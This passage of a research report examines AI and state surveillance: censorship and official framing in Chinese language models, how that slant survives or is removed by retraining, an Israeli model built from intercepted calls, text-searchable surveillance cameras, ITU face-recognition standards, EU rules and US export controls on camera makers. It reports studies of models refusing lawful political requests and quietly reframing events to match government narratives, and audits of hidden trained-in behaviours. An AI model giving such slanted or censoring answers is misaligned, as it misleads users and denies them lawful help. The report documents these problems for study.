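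In a more controlled test, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, changing only the place names to set each request in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place (*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*). The table shows how often the models refused in English.

| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
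| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

One Chinese model, Kimi, wrote a plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city but declined to help with the same petition in China. Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion, even when the organising would support the government. This resembles China's censorship of social media, which tolerates some criticism but tries to prevent collective action. The American models showed weaker versions of both patterns, so neither is unique to companies under Chinese law.

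### From refusals to official answers

Counting refusals misses the cases where a model answers with the government's version of events. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) reports a human review of 128 answers in Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen used official framing in 94% of its answers and DeepSeek-R1 in 78%.

*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that interpret pictures. The images included the man who stood in front of tanks in Beijing in 1989, which a model might describe as a military parade. Over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the share of answers that favoured the official account rose from 4.8% to 33.0%, while refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6%. A user can see that a model has refused, but may not notice a misleading description. The newer models were also larger and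 the last had a different design, so it is unclear whether Alibaba changed the political training or better models produced more fluent propaganda. Human reviewers often disagreed about which answers were slanted.

The slant can extend to answers about other countries. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), from the Slovak research institute CEIAS, put the same 40 questions about 37 places to four Chinese models. The places included Ethiopia, Kazakhstan, Myanmar and Pakistan, all clients of Geedge. On sensitive topics, Kimi switched to Chinese government messages in about one answer in three and DeepSeek in about one in four. When asked how Australia viewed the international order, Kimi soon moved on to the leadership of the Communist Party of China. For the ten worst topics, the rate of such switches was 24% in English and 59% in Mandarin.

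The study's exact rates are uncertain because it asked each question only once per language, used an AI model to score the answers, and accessed the models through an intermediary that may add its own instructions. But US government tests also found a slant. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as American models did. NIST later found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

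### What survives when others retrain a model

Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and adapt the models. According to the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence*, 39% of the new adapted models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, were based on the Chinese model Qwen in the first half of 2025. Political training could reach foreign users this way even if nobody in their country buys surveillance equipment.

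Ito and Takaguchi tested whether Chinese models' restrictions on political topics persist after companies elsewhere retrain them. They put 300 politically sensitive questions to 25 models, including four that Japanese companies had built by retraining the Chinese model Qwen. The Chinese models refused or hedged 40.7% of the time, the retrained Japanese versions 11.7% and Meta's Llama models 5.8%. The retrained models therefore seem to keep some of the restrictions. But the Chinese average covers several families of model, so it doesn't show how much retraining changed Qwen. The word search used to detect refusals would also miss slanted answers.

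Companies build some restrictions into a model's weights. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared the internal workings of Qwen2.5 before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The two versions differed sharply on China-sensitive topics, while a similar comparison of Llama 2 showed no such difference. This suggests that Alibaba's later training, rather than the web text used earlier, produced the sensitivity.

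Other restrictions run on the company's servers and aren't included when someone downloads the model. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) found that Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, blocked 55 of 200 prompts containing claims critical of China before the model could answer. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 gave unusual answers on China, but that the version Amazon hosts did not. CEIAS cites another study that found censorship in copies of R1 running on researchers' own computers, so moving a model to another server doesn't reliably remove the censorship. Amazon's version may have had different settings or instructions.

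Outsiders can remove much of the censorship. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes groups that retrained R1 on uncensored answers or edited its weights, and reports that the modified versions refused fewer political questions while keeping most of their abilities. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports on a test by the American company CTGT, which trained a new model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek's model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, but the new one answered that there was. CTGT tested only one pair of models, and its business is building custom models of this kind.

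A foreign developer who adapts a Chinese model may inherit some of its political bias, but can probably reduce it with further training. The developer first has to know about the bias, and testing only in English may not reveal it.

### Intercepted conversations

Surveillance records can become training text. In March 2025 the Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call reported that Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, was building a language model from intercepted Arabic phone calls and messages, many of them from Palestinians in the occupied territories. This is the clearest known example of a state turning intercepted speech into a language model, although it is not an export, since Israel collected the conversations and built the model for its own use.

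The unit wanted the recordings because existing models had learned mostly from formal written Arabic and were poor at spoken dialects. Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, a former military intelligence technologist, had said publicly that the project needed "psychotic amounts" of data. The model was meant to answer officers' questions about people under surveillance. It was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not find out whether the unit had since begun using it.

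The evidence consists of former officials' accounts and a public talk. No one has published tests of the model, so it is unclear how accurately it interprets what monitored people say. If it misinterprets a joke or slang, an officer could arrest someone based on that mistake. The model could also reproduce private details from the calls, just as commercial models reproduce phrases from Chinese newspapers.

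A vendor would find it harder to build such a model from an exported internet filter. Most traffic is encrypted, and the Ethiopian lists contained only website names, which are no use for training a model to hold a conversation. Equipment that records ordinary phone calls would be a much better source.

### Cameras that answer written requests

Language models are also becoming part of surveillance products. Like a face recogniser, a vision-language model compares lists of numbers, but one list can come from a written phrase instead of a photograph. An operator can type "man in a red jacket carrying a ladder" and get the best matches from hours of video.

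The largest Chinese camera makers already market video search that accepts everyday language to foreign customers. In 2025 Hikvision introduced AcuSeek, a search function for its video recorders, and Dahua offers a similar one called WizSeek. American companies sell comparable tools. Flock, for example, lets police search its number-plate cameras by describing a vehicle in their own words.

Companies are showing police more ambitious systems. *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states* (Zhang, 2026) describes a June exhibition in Beijing where vendors demonstrated analysis with language models to police from China and abroad. The camera maker Tiandy showed a device that it said could measure the heart rate and blood pressure of six people at once. Indonesia expressed interest mainly in Chinese counterterrorism gear, which isn't evidence that it is buying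 language models. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, some Chinese public security systems already use, or may soon use, smaller models trained on the answers of larger ones.

There is good evidence that these products are on sale, but very little evidence of which governments use them. The major safe-city contracts in Uganda, Mauritius and the Philippines are older than the technology. Governments with existing systems could add written search through a software upgrade, which might not appear in any list of deals.

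Searching video by written description also changes how embedded values affect police work. If an officer types "suspicious person", the software ranks everyone in the video by how closely they resemble pictures that people on the web have described that way. The results may look objective even though nobody has defined "suspicious". A police force can measure a face recogniser's false alarm rate before using it, but it can't test every phrase an officer might type.

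The slant Yang and colleagues found in Qwen's descriptions could also matter for surveillance if a camera maker built its product on such a model. They tested Qwen on pictures of famous political events, so a better check would be to run the same footage of a peaceful march through several models and compare how often each one calls it a riot.

### Companies' limits on surveillance

Some AI companies forbid customers to use their models for surveillance. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits predictive policing, tracking people without their consent and identifying content for a government to censor, although the company has made exceptions for selected government agencies. OpenAI's policies prohibit social scoring and live face recognition in public places for law enforcement.

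These rules have had some effect. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts, probably Chinese, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help debug a tool for monitoring social media. The users said the tool looked for posts about protests in Western countries and sent reports to Chinese authorities. In October OpenAI reported more bans, including one on a user who had wanted help with a proposal for a system that would compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records and warn the authorities about their movements. OpenAI found no sign that its models were running either system.

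The February case also shows why such rules have limited reach. The monitoring tool appeared to run on a version of Meta's Llama, which anyone can download. Meta's licence restricts surveillance too, but people can run the model without an account that Meta could close. A ban on one company's service may only push a user towards a model with open weights, many of which are now nearly as good.

Governments can also press companies to drop limits on how their models are used. In early 2026 the US defence department wanted permission to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. The department replied that such surveillance was already illegal and that a supplier should not decide what the armed forces may do. Anthropic answered that the law had not kept up, because agencies can buy records of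 people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of someone's life. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department moved to label the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic sued in March.

The dispute was about surveillance inside the United States. Anthropic said it supported lawful foreign intelligence work, so its terms would not have protected people in other countries from American surveillance even if Anthropic had won every point.

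### A test for exported filters

No published study has followed text from a country with an imported filter into a later model and shown that the filter changed the model's answers. Such a study could be done with public data, and Ethiopia and Myanmar would be good places to start.

Researchers would first collect Amharic and Burmese pages that Common Crawl saved before and after Geedge's equipment was installed. FineWeb's non-English collection has Amharic pages from several years before and after the company arrived in Ethiopia around 2021. The collection ends in mid-2024, just as Myanmar began blocking VPNs nationwide, so researchers would need newer Burmese pages.

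They would then measure how much of the political text criticises the government, and compare the change with that in similar languages whose countries had not bought a filter:

$$\text{effect} = (B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

Here $B$ is the share of critical pages in Burmese and $C$ is the average share in the comparison languages. If $B$ fell from 30% to 18% and $C$ fell from 30% to 27%, the estimated effect would be a fall of 9 percentage points.

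Something else could have caused some or all of that fall. Myanmar had a coup in 2021 and Ethiopia a civil war, and both governments arrested journalists. Independent outlets around the world have also started to block the software that collects pages for AI training. Comparing websites in the same language would help separate these causes. If Burmese sites that the filter blocked published much less afterwards, while similar sites that remained open did not, the filter would be a more likely cause than the coup.

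The last step would be to train one copy of a small model on text from before the filter and another on an equal amount of text from after it, then ask both the same questions in Burmese. A third copy could be trained on the later text plus older articles from sites that had stopped publishing. If its answers were closer to those of the first copy, the loss of those sites would probably explain much of the change.

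The researchers might well find no effect, because many Burmese journalists now publish from exile, where the filter can't stop them from writing and Common Crawl can still save their work. In that case, the filter would keep people in Myanmar from reading articles that language models abroad could learn from.

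## Facial recognition standards at the United Nations telecoms agency

A vendor can shape other companies' products if its design becomes a technical standard. Chinese companies have proposed many standards for camera surveillance at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms, which has nearly 200 member states. The ITU's public catalogue is good evidence of which standards the agency approved. There is far less evidence that governments then adopted them, and any effect on later AI models is inferred.

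### From a company's proposal to a Recommendation

ITU calls its standards Recommendations, and no country or company has to follow them. Governments, companies and universities that belong to ITU's standards arm can submit proposals. ITU (2021) lists 105 contributions for one meeting in April 2021, including some from the British government, the Russian operator Rostelecom and Waseda University in Tokyo.

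A committee called a study group decides which proposals to take up. Its members then revise drafts and try to reach consensus, which typically takes about two years. A subgroup handles video surveillance. Its terms of reference, ITU's *Intelligent visual systems and services*, describe the field as "highly connected to smart city and safe city construction". They list 18 topics for study, including one on privacy and security but none on human rights.

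Chinese organisations do most of the writing in this subgroup. Of the last 50 contributions received for the April 2021 meeting, 12 concerned video surveillance. Chinese companies, universities and state bodies wrote ten, and the other two were European proposals to stop work on face recognition. ITU's *The impact of technical standards on human rights* cites a finding by the UN human rights office that standards reflect the interests and values of the people who help draft them.

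ITU approves many Recommendations through a fast track. Once the study group consents to a draft, ITU posts the text for four weeks of comments. If nobody raises a serious objection, the draft becomes a Recommendation without another meeting. According to ITU's *Protocols for intelligent video surveillance systems* (2022), one surveillance standard went from consent to approval in 47 days.

The fast track is only for texts without policy or regulatory implications, as Campos (2022) explains in a tutorial for study group leaders. For other texts, ITU formally consults governments, and the final meeting can approve the draft only if no government present objects. A single government can therefore stop a face-recognition standard more easily if the standard is treated as having such implications.

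An approved Recommendation is voluntary until someone with authority requires it, for example when a regulator writes it into law or a ministry specifies it in a tender. Companies that ignore it then lose the business. World Trade Organization rules add some pressure, because they require members to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. Buyers also need a way to check that products comply. In April 2021 the study group agreed a test specification for surveillance networks, which it intended to use in a pilot scheme for testing products, according to ITU (2021).

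Common standards can help the buyer. If cameras and control rooms from different companies work together, a government like Ghana's can expand its system without going back to the original vendor. But the company that wrote the standard probably has a compliant product already, while its competitors have to redesign theirs.

### The drafts from ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom

In December 2019 the Financial Times reported, citing leaked ITU documents, that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing standards for face recognition, video monitoring, and the surveillance of cities and vehicles (*Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards*). The newspaper described this as an attempt to open up new markets in the developing world.

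The face-recognition draft required systems to keep a database of personal features. Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses* lists race, skin colour, face style, birthmarks, scars and other demographic characteristics. The proposals also suggested using the technology for policing, monitoring employees and spotting specific targets in crowds, according to Engadget's *Chinese companies want to help shape global facial recognition standards*.

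A race field sorts people into groups, unlike a record of a scar or birthmark, which can help to identify one person. Operators could enter race by hand, but hardly for every passer-by. Filling the field automatically would require a model trained to assign racial labels, as some Chinese companies' models were for Uyghurs. The draft could therefore have spread embedded values very directly, by making race classification an ordinary feature of surveillance products, even those of companies with no particular interest in it.

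ITU had accepted a related standard for smart street lights in June 2019, which included an option to add video monitoring to lampposts. ZTE and China Mobile had proposed the standard, and a source working closely with ITU told the Financial Times that it closely matched the design of ZTE's Smart Street 2.0. The resemblance gave ZTE a head start, but it isn't proof of a scheme, since companies tend to propose what they already know how to build.

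Critics said that use cases and lists of required data were policy decisions that did not belong in a technical specification. Mehwish Ansari of Article 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, said the ITU's standards meetings had "virtually no human rights, consumer protection, or data protection experts present". She also thought it was too early to set standards for the technology.

Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* presents the case for the standards: face recognition also unlocks phones and finds missing people, and different brands need common file formats to work together. A standard for MP3 files defines how to encode sound, but not which songs people may record. On this view, a standards body is the wrong place to settle human rights questions.

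That defence is reasonable for a file format, but not for a rule that systems must store people's race, because such a rule determines what the police record as well as how they record it. The companies could have standardised the format of a database entry and left each country to decide which features to include.

Another argument in China's favour is that it was largely absent when others wrote the rules for the internet. American and European companies remain heavily involved in other standards bodies, where they presumably also propose designs that suit their products. The content of the face-recognition draft is therefore a better reason to object to it than its sponsors' nationality.

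Humanitarian groups told Axios they feared a feedback loop, in which standards help Chinese surveillance companies sell abroad and the profits pay for more research into tools of repression. The research on Chinese police contracts makes it plausible that profits would be spent this way, but it covered only domestic sales.

### How the face-recognition draft failed

*Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017), a draft in ITU's catalogue, matches the leaked document in subject and date. ITU registered the draft in November 2017, and its editors were still revising it in October 2019. Biometric Update expected them to finish by the end of that year and send it through the fast track.

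Instead, ITU moved the draft to the slower process in March 2020 and confirmed the change in June. By then, 14 European countries and the EU had requested this change in ITU's *Observations and request to change the approval procedure from AAP to TAP* (2020). Canada and the United States had also jointly proposed how to proceed. The subgroup debated the options in June but reached no consensus, according to ITU (2020).

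In April 2021, 19 European countries and the EU called for an end to the work (*Proposal to discontinue the work item*, ITU, 2021), and Britain made a similar proposal. The study group agreed to stop. Its chairman, Noah Luo of Huawei, called the draft a "controversial standard" in his report. Because any one of those governments could have blocked final approval, the sponsors had little to gain by continuing.

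The ITU shows these proposals only to members, so the governments' reasons aren't public. They may have objected to storing people's race, to the companies behind the draft, or to any ITU standard for face recognition. Governments that objected only to the companies might accept the same list of features from a European company, so the reason matters for predicting how they would respond to another proposal.

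Some later accounts did not reflect the outcome. *Geopolitical implications of AI and digital surveillance adoption*, a 2022 Brookings policy brief, described Chinese companies as the only companies proposing face-recognition standards on ITU's fast track. By then the draft had been off the fast track for about two years.

### The surveillance standards that ITU did adopt

The objections stopped only one text. At the same meeting in April 2021, the study group consented to three other surveillance standards, on software-defined cameras, testing networks, and edge computing (analysing video close to the camera). It also began work on four more.

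China Mobile, China Telecom and Huawei proposed requirements for an "intelligent surveillance camera" at that meeting. A Recommendation on the same subject, F.743.19, followed in December 2022. ITU (2022) summarises it as grading cameras on their analysis functions, including detecting targets, extracting their features and identifying behaviour. The summary doesn't mention faces, although a face could be a target.

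Dahua, Huawei, China Telecom and a Beijing security company supported H.627.3, the standard that took only 47 days to approve. It lets parts of a surveillance system exchange "recognition information", which ITU's *Protocols for intelligent video surveillance systems* (2021) defines as including images and "structured description data". A structured description might record that a man is wearing a red jacket, but the term is broad enough to include his race. Some of the abandoned draft's features could therefore return as data fields in a protocol that attracts much less attention. The summary doesn't show whether this has happened.

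ITU (2015) had already set requirements for systems that identify "specific objects, behaviours or attributes" in video and turn them into structured data. H.626.5, the Recommendation that defines the overall architecture, dates from 2019, and ITU revised it in 2022. It describes how a system stores the results of video analysis and lets users search and share them (ITU, 2022).

Three newer ITU texts are more relevant to how developers train later models. ITU approved *Requirements and architecture of an algorithm-training system for intelligent video surveillance* in December 2022. A companion text, *Protocols of algorithm-training systems for intelligent video surveillance*, followed in 2025. In March 2025 ITU also approved *Requirements and framework of model generalization system in intelligent video surveillance*. A model generalises when it works on data unlike its training data, such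 as video from a different city.

If vendors built these functions into the systems they export, a police force could routinely retrain a model on local footage. This would make it technically easier to send data back to the vendor, because footage from different countries would already be in a form that the vendor's training software could use. But a government could also train the model on its own servers and send nothing back. The outcome would depend on the contract and on who can log in to the system.

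By July 2026 the subgroup was spending much of its time on industry. Three of the four texts for which it gained consent that month covered inspecting solar farms, electrical substations and underground cable channels, and the fourth covered digital models for video surveillance systems. ITU (2026) reports that 509 people from 35 countries attended the study group's meeting, so most member states sent nobody. Luo was still chair. One of the two editors of the abandoned face-recognition draft now leads the surveillance subgroup.

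Two international bodies besides the ITU, ISO and IEC, also write such rules. iTeh's *Use of biometrics in video surveillance systems* describes one of their standards, which covers face recognition on surveillance cameras. It gives guidance on how to choose images for a watch list and how large the list can be for a given level of performance. That guidance could help police avoid the many false alarms that a long list produces.

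SenseTime, a Chinese face-recognition company, leads the face group of China's national biometrics committee, with Huawei as one of two deputies, according to SESEC's *China's Biometrics Standardization Technical Committee (SAC/TC28/SC37) 2025 Review* (2026). In 2025 the committee led a delegation to New Zealand to promote Chinese proposals to ISO and IEC, and continued promoting them at meetings in Singapore.

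### Whether African governments adopt the standards

The main concern in 2019 was that ITU standards might become policy in poorer countries. Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital, a company that works on human rights online, told the Financial Times that African states "tend to go along with" proposals from China and ITU because they lack the resources to write their own standards. Biometric Update, Engadget and Axios repeated versions of this concern, but none named an African law or tender that cites an ITU surveillance standard.

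The face-recognition draft can't be an example of the claim because ITU never approved it, but the claim could still be true of the standards that ITU did approve. Good evidence would be a law, a regulator's list of mandatory standards or a tender that cites a code such as "H.627.3". The evidence would be stronger if a government had rejected a bid because the equipment did not comply with the standard.

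Laws seem unlikely to cite an ITU standard, since almost none of the eleven African countries in the March 2026 study has a law written for public cameras, face recognition or AI. Tenders are more likely to cite one, but governments often skip them. Mauritius used a national security exemption to avoid competitive bidding, and the terms of a tied Chinese loan may set the suppliers before anyone discusses specifications. Citing an ITU standard in such a contract would not affect who won it, but could limit the government's choice when it later replaced the equipment.

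Tom Duesterberg of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Axios that China offers equipment and funding on condition that countries use its standards. But the tied loans that researchers described in Africa were tied to companies rather than standards. A government that buys a control room from Huawei will use whatever protocols the equipment supports, whether or not ITU has approved them. In these cases the loan probably affects which technology a country uses more than the standard does.

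African regulators also take part in setting standards. An official of Kenya's communications authority is one of the study group's vice-chairs, although this doesn't show how much influence Kenya has over texts on surveillance.

### UNESCO's recommendation and the EU's bans

Other international rules are meant to restrict surveillance. In November 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. It states that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". China was among the countries that adopted it.

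The UNESCO recommendation isn't binding, and it doesn't define mass surveillance precisely enough to settle whether a particular camera network counts. China can support the text while maintaining that its cameras fight crime and that its social credit programmes mostly deal with companies and debtors. The recommendation is also harder to put into a contract than an ITU standard, because a ministry can test whether a camera supports a protocol but has no comparable test for mass surveillance. Its main value is political, since campaigners in almost any country can point out that their government accepted the principle.

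The EU's AI Act is binding law, and its bans have applied since February 2025. It forbids social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to penalties in an unrelated part of life. It also bans building face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act does not stop European companies from exporting a system they couldn't sell at home.

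Police may use live face recognition in public places for only three purposes: to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping or trafficking, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to look for suspects in certain serious crimes. Each country must first pass a law permitting such use. Police also need approval from a court or an independent authority, although in an emergency they can start without it and apply within 24 hours.

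Police in Kampala or Lahore can use their cameras more freely than these exceptions allow, but the ban covers only live identification. Police who run face recognition on recordings, as Ugandan police may have done after the protests of November 2020, would come under the Act's less strict rules for high-risk systems. Biometric Update reports that the EU has provisionally agreed to postpone these rules, including those for biometric systems.

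The Act also bans software that uses biometric data to infer a person's race, religion or political opinions. The ban exempts the categorising of biometric data for law enforcement, so a European police force might still be able to use a race field like the one in the abandoned ITU draft, subject to data protection and discrimination law. European governments stopped a global standard that included race, but kept this exception for their own police.

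### Belgrade's cameras and the missing law

After Serbian officials announced a surveillance project in Belgrade in 2019, police put up Huawei cameras capable of face recognition, although no law clearly allowed them to use that function. Later that year, Serbia's data protection commissioner found that the interior ministry's risk assessment did not meet the legal requirements. The SHARE Foundation and other activists mapped the cameras and campaigned against the system.

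In 2021 the government published a draft police law that would have provided a legal basis for biometric surveillance in public places. It withdrew the draft that September after objections from Serbian and international groups. It published a second draft in December 2022 and withdrew it within weeks, again after public opposition.

The order of events suggests that the cameras created pressure for a law. Both drafts came after the installation began, and a government that has paid for face recognition has an obvious reason to make it legal. But the government may have wanted these powers from the start and bought the cameras to get them. Internal documents from before the purchase could show whether it did. Either way, having the equipment wasn't enough to get the law passed.

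Campaigners could stop the drafts partly because the government had to publish them. They would find it harder to stop police from quietly switching on face recognition software in cameras already in place. An independent check of the control room's settings and search logs would show whether the lack of a law has kept it off.

Serbia is a candidate for EU membership, so it has to bring its laws into line with the EU's over time. Opponents of unrestricted live face recognition in Belgrade could cite the AI Act. The government could also use the Act to write a third draft, copying its exceptions for missing people, terrorism and serious crime, and say that it was only following European law.

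## United States trade controls on Hikvision, Tiandy and Sandvine

The main American trade control on surveillance companies is the Entity List, a public list of foreign organisations that may not receive American goods and software without a licence. Hikvision and Tiandy, two Chinese camera makers, are on it. Sandvine, the Canadian maker of internet monitoring equipment, was on it for eight months in 2024. Hikvision's foreign sales almost doubled in the five years after its listing. Sandvine left or promised to leave 56 countries, but Geedge had already taken over its work in Pakistan.

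Official notices and company accounts are good evidence of what the US government did and how the vendors fared, but there is much less evidence of what police and censors did afterwards.

### What a listing blocks

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, publishes the Entity List. A committee from several departments decides which organisations are on it. The committee can add an organisation by majority vote if it has "reasonable cause to believe" that the organisation has acted, or may act, against American security or foreign policy interests. Removing an organisation requires a unanimous vote.

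An Entity List entry restricts what other companies may send to the listed organisation. It covers American products anywhere in the world, and foreign products in which controlled American parts or software make up more than a set share of the value. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) listed Hikvision and requires exporters to get a licence for every such item. Officials refuse applications by default, but they consider a few categories case by case, mainly safety equipment such as explosives detectors and protection against chemical agents.

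The Entity List entry doesn't forbid Hikvision to sell anything. The company needs no American licence to sell the police in Harare a camera built from Chinese parts, and cameras already installed keep working. Separate American rules stop federal agencies from buying Hikvision's equipment and keep its new models off the US market. The Treasury could go further by freezing a vendor's assets and barring Americans from doing business with it, which would also make banks in other countries wary of dealing with it.

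Some entries are stricter than others. In December 2022 the bureau listed Tiandy in the same rule as 21 Chinese organisations connected with AI chips. The restrictions on those 21 also cover certain foreign-made products that depend on American technology, even if they contain no American parts. Tiandy's entry didn't include that extra restriction, so a foreign factory could still sell it many basic camera chips.

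A listing could weaken the vendor by making parts scarce, change the vendor's conduct, or prevent a buyer from misusing the technology. A vendor can lose money without changing its behaviour, and even if it reforms completely, its former customer can buy the same technology elsewhere.

### Hikvision since October 2019

The October 2019 rule listed Hikvision with seven other companies, including Dahua, Megvii and SenseTime, and 20 police bodies in Xinjiang. The bureau listed them for their part in the mass detention and surveillance of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. It did not cite Hikvision's foreign sales, although the company already operated in more than 150 countries, according to Hikvision's *2019 Annual Report* (2020).

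The table compares the year of the listing with 2024. The figures come from Hikvision (2020), its two annual reports and simple arithmetic.

| Billion yuan | 2019 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseas revenue | 16.2 | 31.9 | +96% |
| Domestic revenue | 41.4 | 60.6 | +46% |
| Net profit | 12.4 | 12.0 | −4% |
| Research and development | 5.5 | 11.9 | +116% |

Hikvision's foreign sales grew about twice as fast as its sales in China. They were also more profitable in 2024, with a gross margin of 46% compared with 43% in China, according to the company's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). The growth began soon after the listing. Platonov reported in *China's Surveillance Giant Hikvision's Shares Up 11% Thus Far in 2020* (2020) that overseas sales rose 8.6% in the first half of 2020 while domestic sales fell slightly.

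The listing may still have cost Hikvision a lot. Its total revenue grew 19% in 2018 and 16% in 2019, then averaged about 10% growth a year until 2024. The company spent 9.5% of revenue on research in 2019 and 12.8% in 2024. At the 2019 rate, it would have spent about 3.1 billion yuan less on research in 2024, equal to a quarter of that year's profit.

Some of that money probably went toward replacing American parts. But research was already taking a growing share of revenue before the listing, and Hikvision was also developing large AI models. China's weak property market and tight public budgets hurt sales too, and revenue from the division that serves Chinese public bodies fell 12% in 2024. A fairer test would compare Hikvision with Uniview, another large Chinese camera maker, which Washington did not list until December 2024.

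### Chips and new products

Hikvision's AI recorders had used processors from the American company Nvidia, and many of its cameras had used chips from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon. In 2020 the United States also stopped foreign factories from using American technology to make chips for Huawei, so both sources became harder to use. Hikvision's annual reports describe its response only in general terms, such as finding more suppliers and managing its inventory.

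In 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security added the Chinese memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory to the Entity List because of the risk that it would divert restricted goods to Huawei and Hikvision (*Additions and Revisions to the Entity List and Conforming Removal*, 2022). The bureau did not describe any actual shipment.

By 2026 the AI boom was also disrupting Hikvision's supplies. Hikvision's *2026年7月25日投资者关系活动记录表* (2026), the record of a call with investors, lists four external difficulties. The first is the shortage and soaring price of memory and other components, caused by demand from AI data centres. The last is pressure on Chinese technology from the United States and its allies. The company had increased its inventory by 44% in six months, to 29.5 billion yuan, partly to guard against shortages. It did not name its suppliers.

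The listing has not stopped Hikvision from developing newer kinds of AI. Hikvision (2026) describes Guanlan, a family of models that work with both images and language. On the July call, the company said it had launched more than 1,000 products based on large models and sold over 100,000 devices that let users search video by typing a description. It didn't say how many of those devices went abroad. American controls may have delayed these products or made them more expensive, but buyers can now get them.

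Hikvision also has owners and customers that Washington can't easily influence. Its third-quarter report, *2026年三季度报告* (2026), shows that three shareholders from the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group hold about 42% of the shares. Hikvision's largest customer accounted for only 0.6% of sales in 2024, so losing any one buyer would hardly matter. In the first nine months of 2026, revenue rose 12.6% from a year earlier and profit rose 38.6%. But growth in its main business abroad slowed to 5.8% in the first half of 2026, which the company blames on turmoil in some regions.

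### Sales to Chinese police

Some evidence suggests that Hikvision changed its conduct, though late and only in part. The Financial Times reported in December 2024 that the company was ending contracts with local authorities in Xinjiang, about five years after the listing. Hikvision was defiant in its letter to shareholders the following April, complaining of "severe repression in some foreign countries" and promising to earn a larger share of its revenue abroad.

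Hikvision also remains a major supplier to Chinese police. In *Monitoring the Frontier*, a report for the Washington research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) examined government and corporate records from Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. She found that police were the main buyers of surveillance equipment and were acquiring AI systems for biometric recognition. Most projects went through Chinese distributors, especially the three big telecoms companies.

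Kondi describes procurement networks designed to stay ahead of sanctions and export controls, with foreign companies still in the supply chain. Chinese buyers therefore seem to be getting around at least some of the restrictions. But a foreign part in a police contract isn't necessarily a breach, since many foreign products need no American licence. A Chinese police force also doesn't break American law by buying a Chinese camera.

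Distributors make the controls harder to enforce. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the final user is a listed police bureau, even when a telecoms company places the order, but the exporter may see only the telecoms company's name. Kondi recommends measures aimed at distributors and final users as well as manufacturers. These measures would matter most for parts that China can't yet make, because they can't stop a Chinese factory from supplying a Chinese police force.

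### Tiandy and the Revolutionary Guard

The bureau listed Tiandy in December 2022, under the Chinese name Tianjin Tiandi Weiye, over the surveillance of minorities in Xinjiang. It also said Tiandy had helped Iran's Revolutionary Guard, a powerful military force, to obtain American products. These grounds differ from the frequent description of Tiandy as a company listed for selling cameras to Iran. The notice doesn't mention headscarves or the protests that had begun in Iran three months earlier.

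IPVM had reported in December 2021 that Tiandy supplied Iran's police, armed forces and Revolutionary Guard, and that some of its video recorders contained Intel processors. This probably explains the official wording. American law already restricted exports of American technology to Iran, and a Chinese-made recorder containing enough of it could break those rules. Supplying a Tiandy camera with no American technology would not break them, regardless of how the Iranian police used it.

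Intel said in December 2022 that it had stopped doing business with Tiandy, which is the clearest sign that the affair hurt the company. Comparable sales figures are hard to find, so it is unclear how much harm Tiandy suffered or how quickly it found other processors.

Tiandy was still selling to police in June 2026, despite the listing. Zhang reports that at the Beijing police exhibition the company recommended its vital-signs camera for the area where suspects wait for interrogation. Four cameras could monitor two dozen people. Tiandy said the system could also track detainees' locations, warn of a medical crisis, and flag officers who broke the rules by questioning someone alone. Some of these functions could protect detainees if anyone outside the police saw the alerts.

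### Cameras and Iran's headscarf law

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public. In September 2022, shortly before Mahsa Amini died in the custody of the morality police, a senior official said the government planned to use face recognition to identify women on public transport who broke the rule. Her death set off months of protests. In April 2023, police announced that they would use cameras in public places to find women without headscarves.

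The best-documented part of this campaign concerns cars. A camera or an officer records a woman driving or riding without a headscarf, and police use the number plate to look up the owner. They text the owner a warning, and after repeated warnings they can immobilise or confiscate the car. By mid-June 2023 police had sent almost a million warnings and confiscated about 2,000 cars, according to official figures that Amnesty International published. This method doesn't require face recognition, and the warning may go to a husband or father who wasn't in the car.

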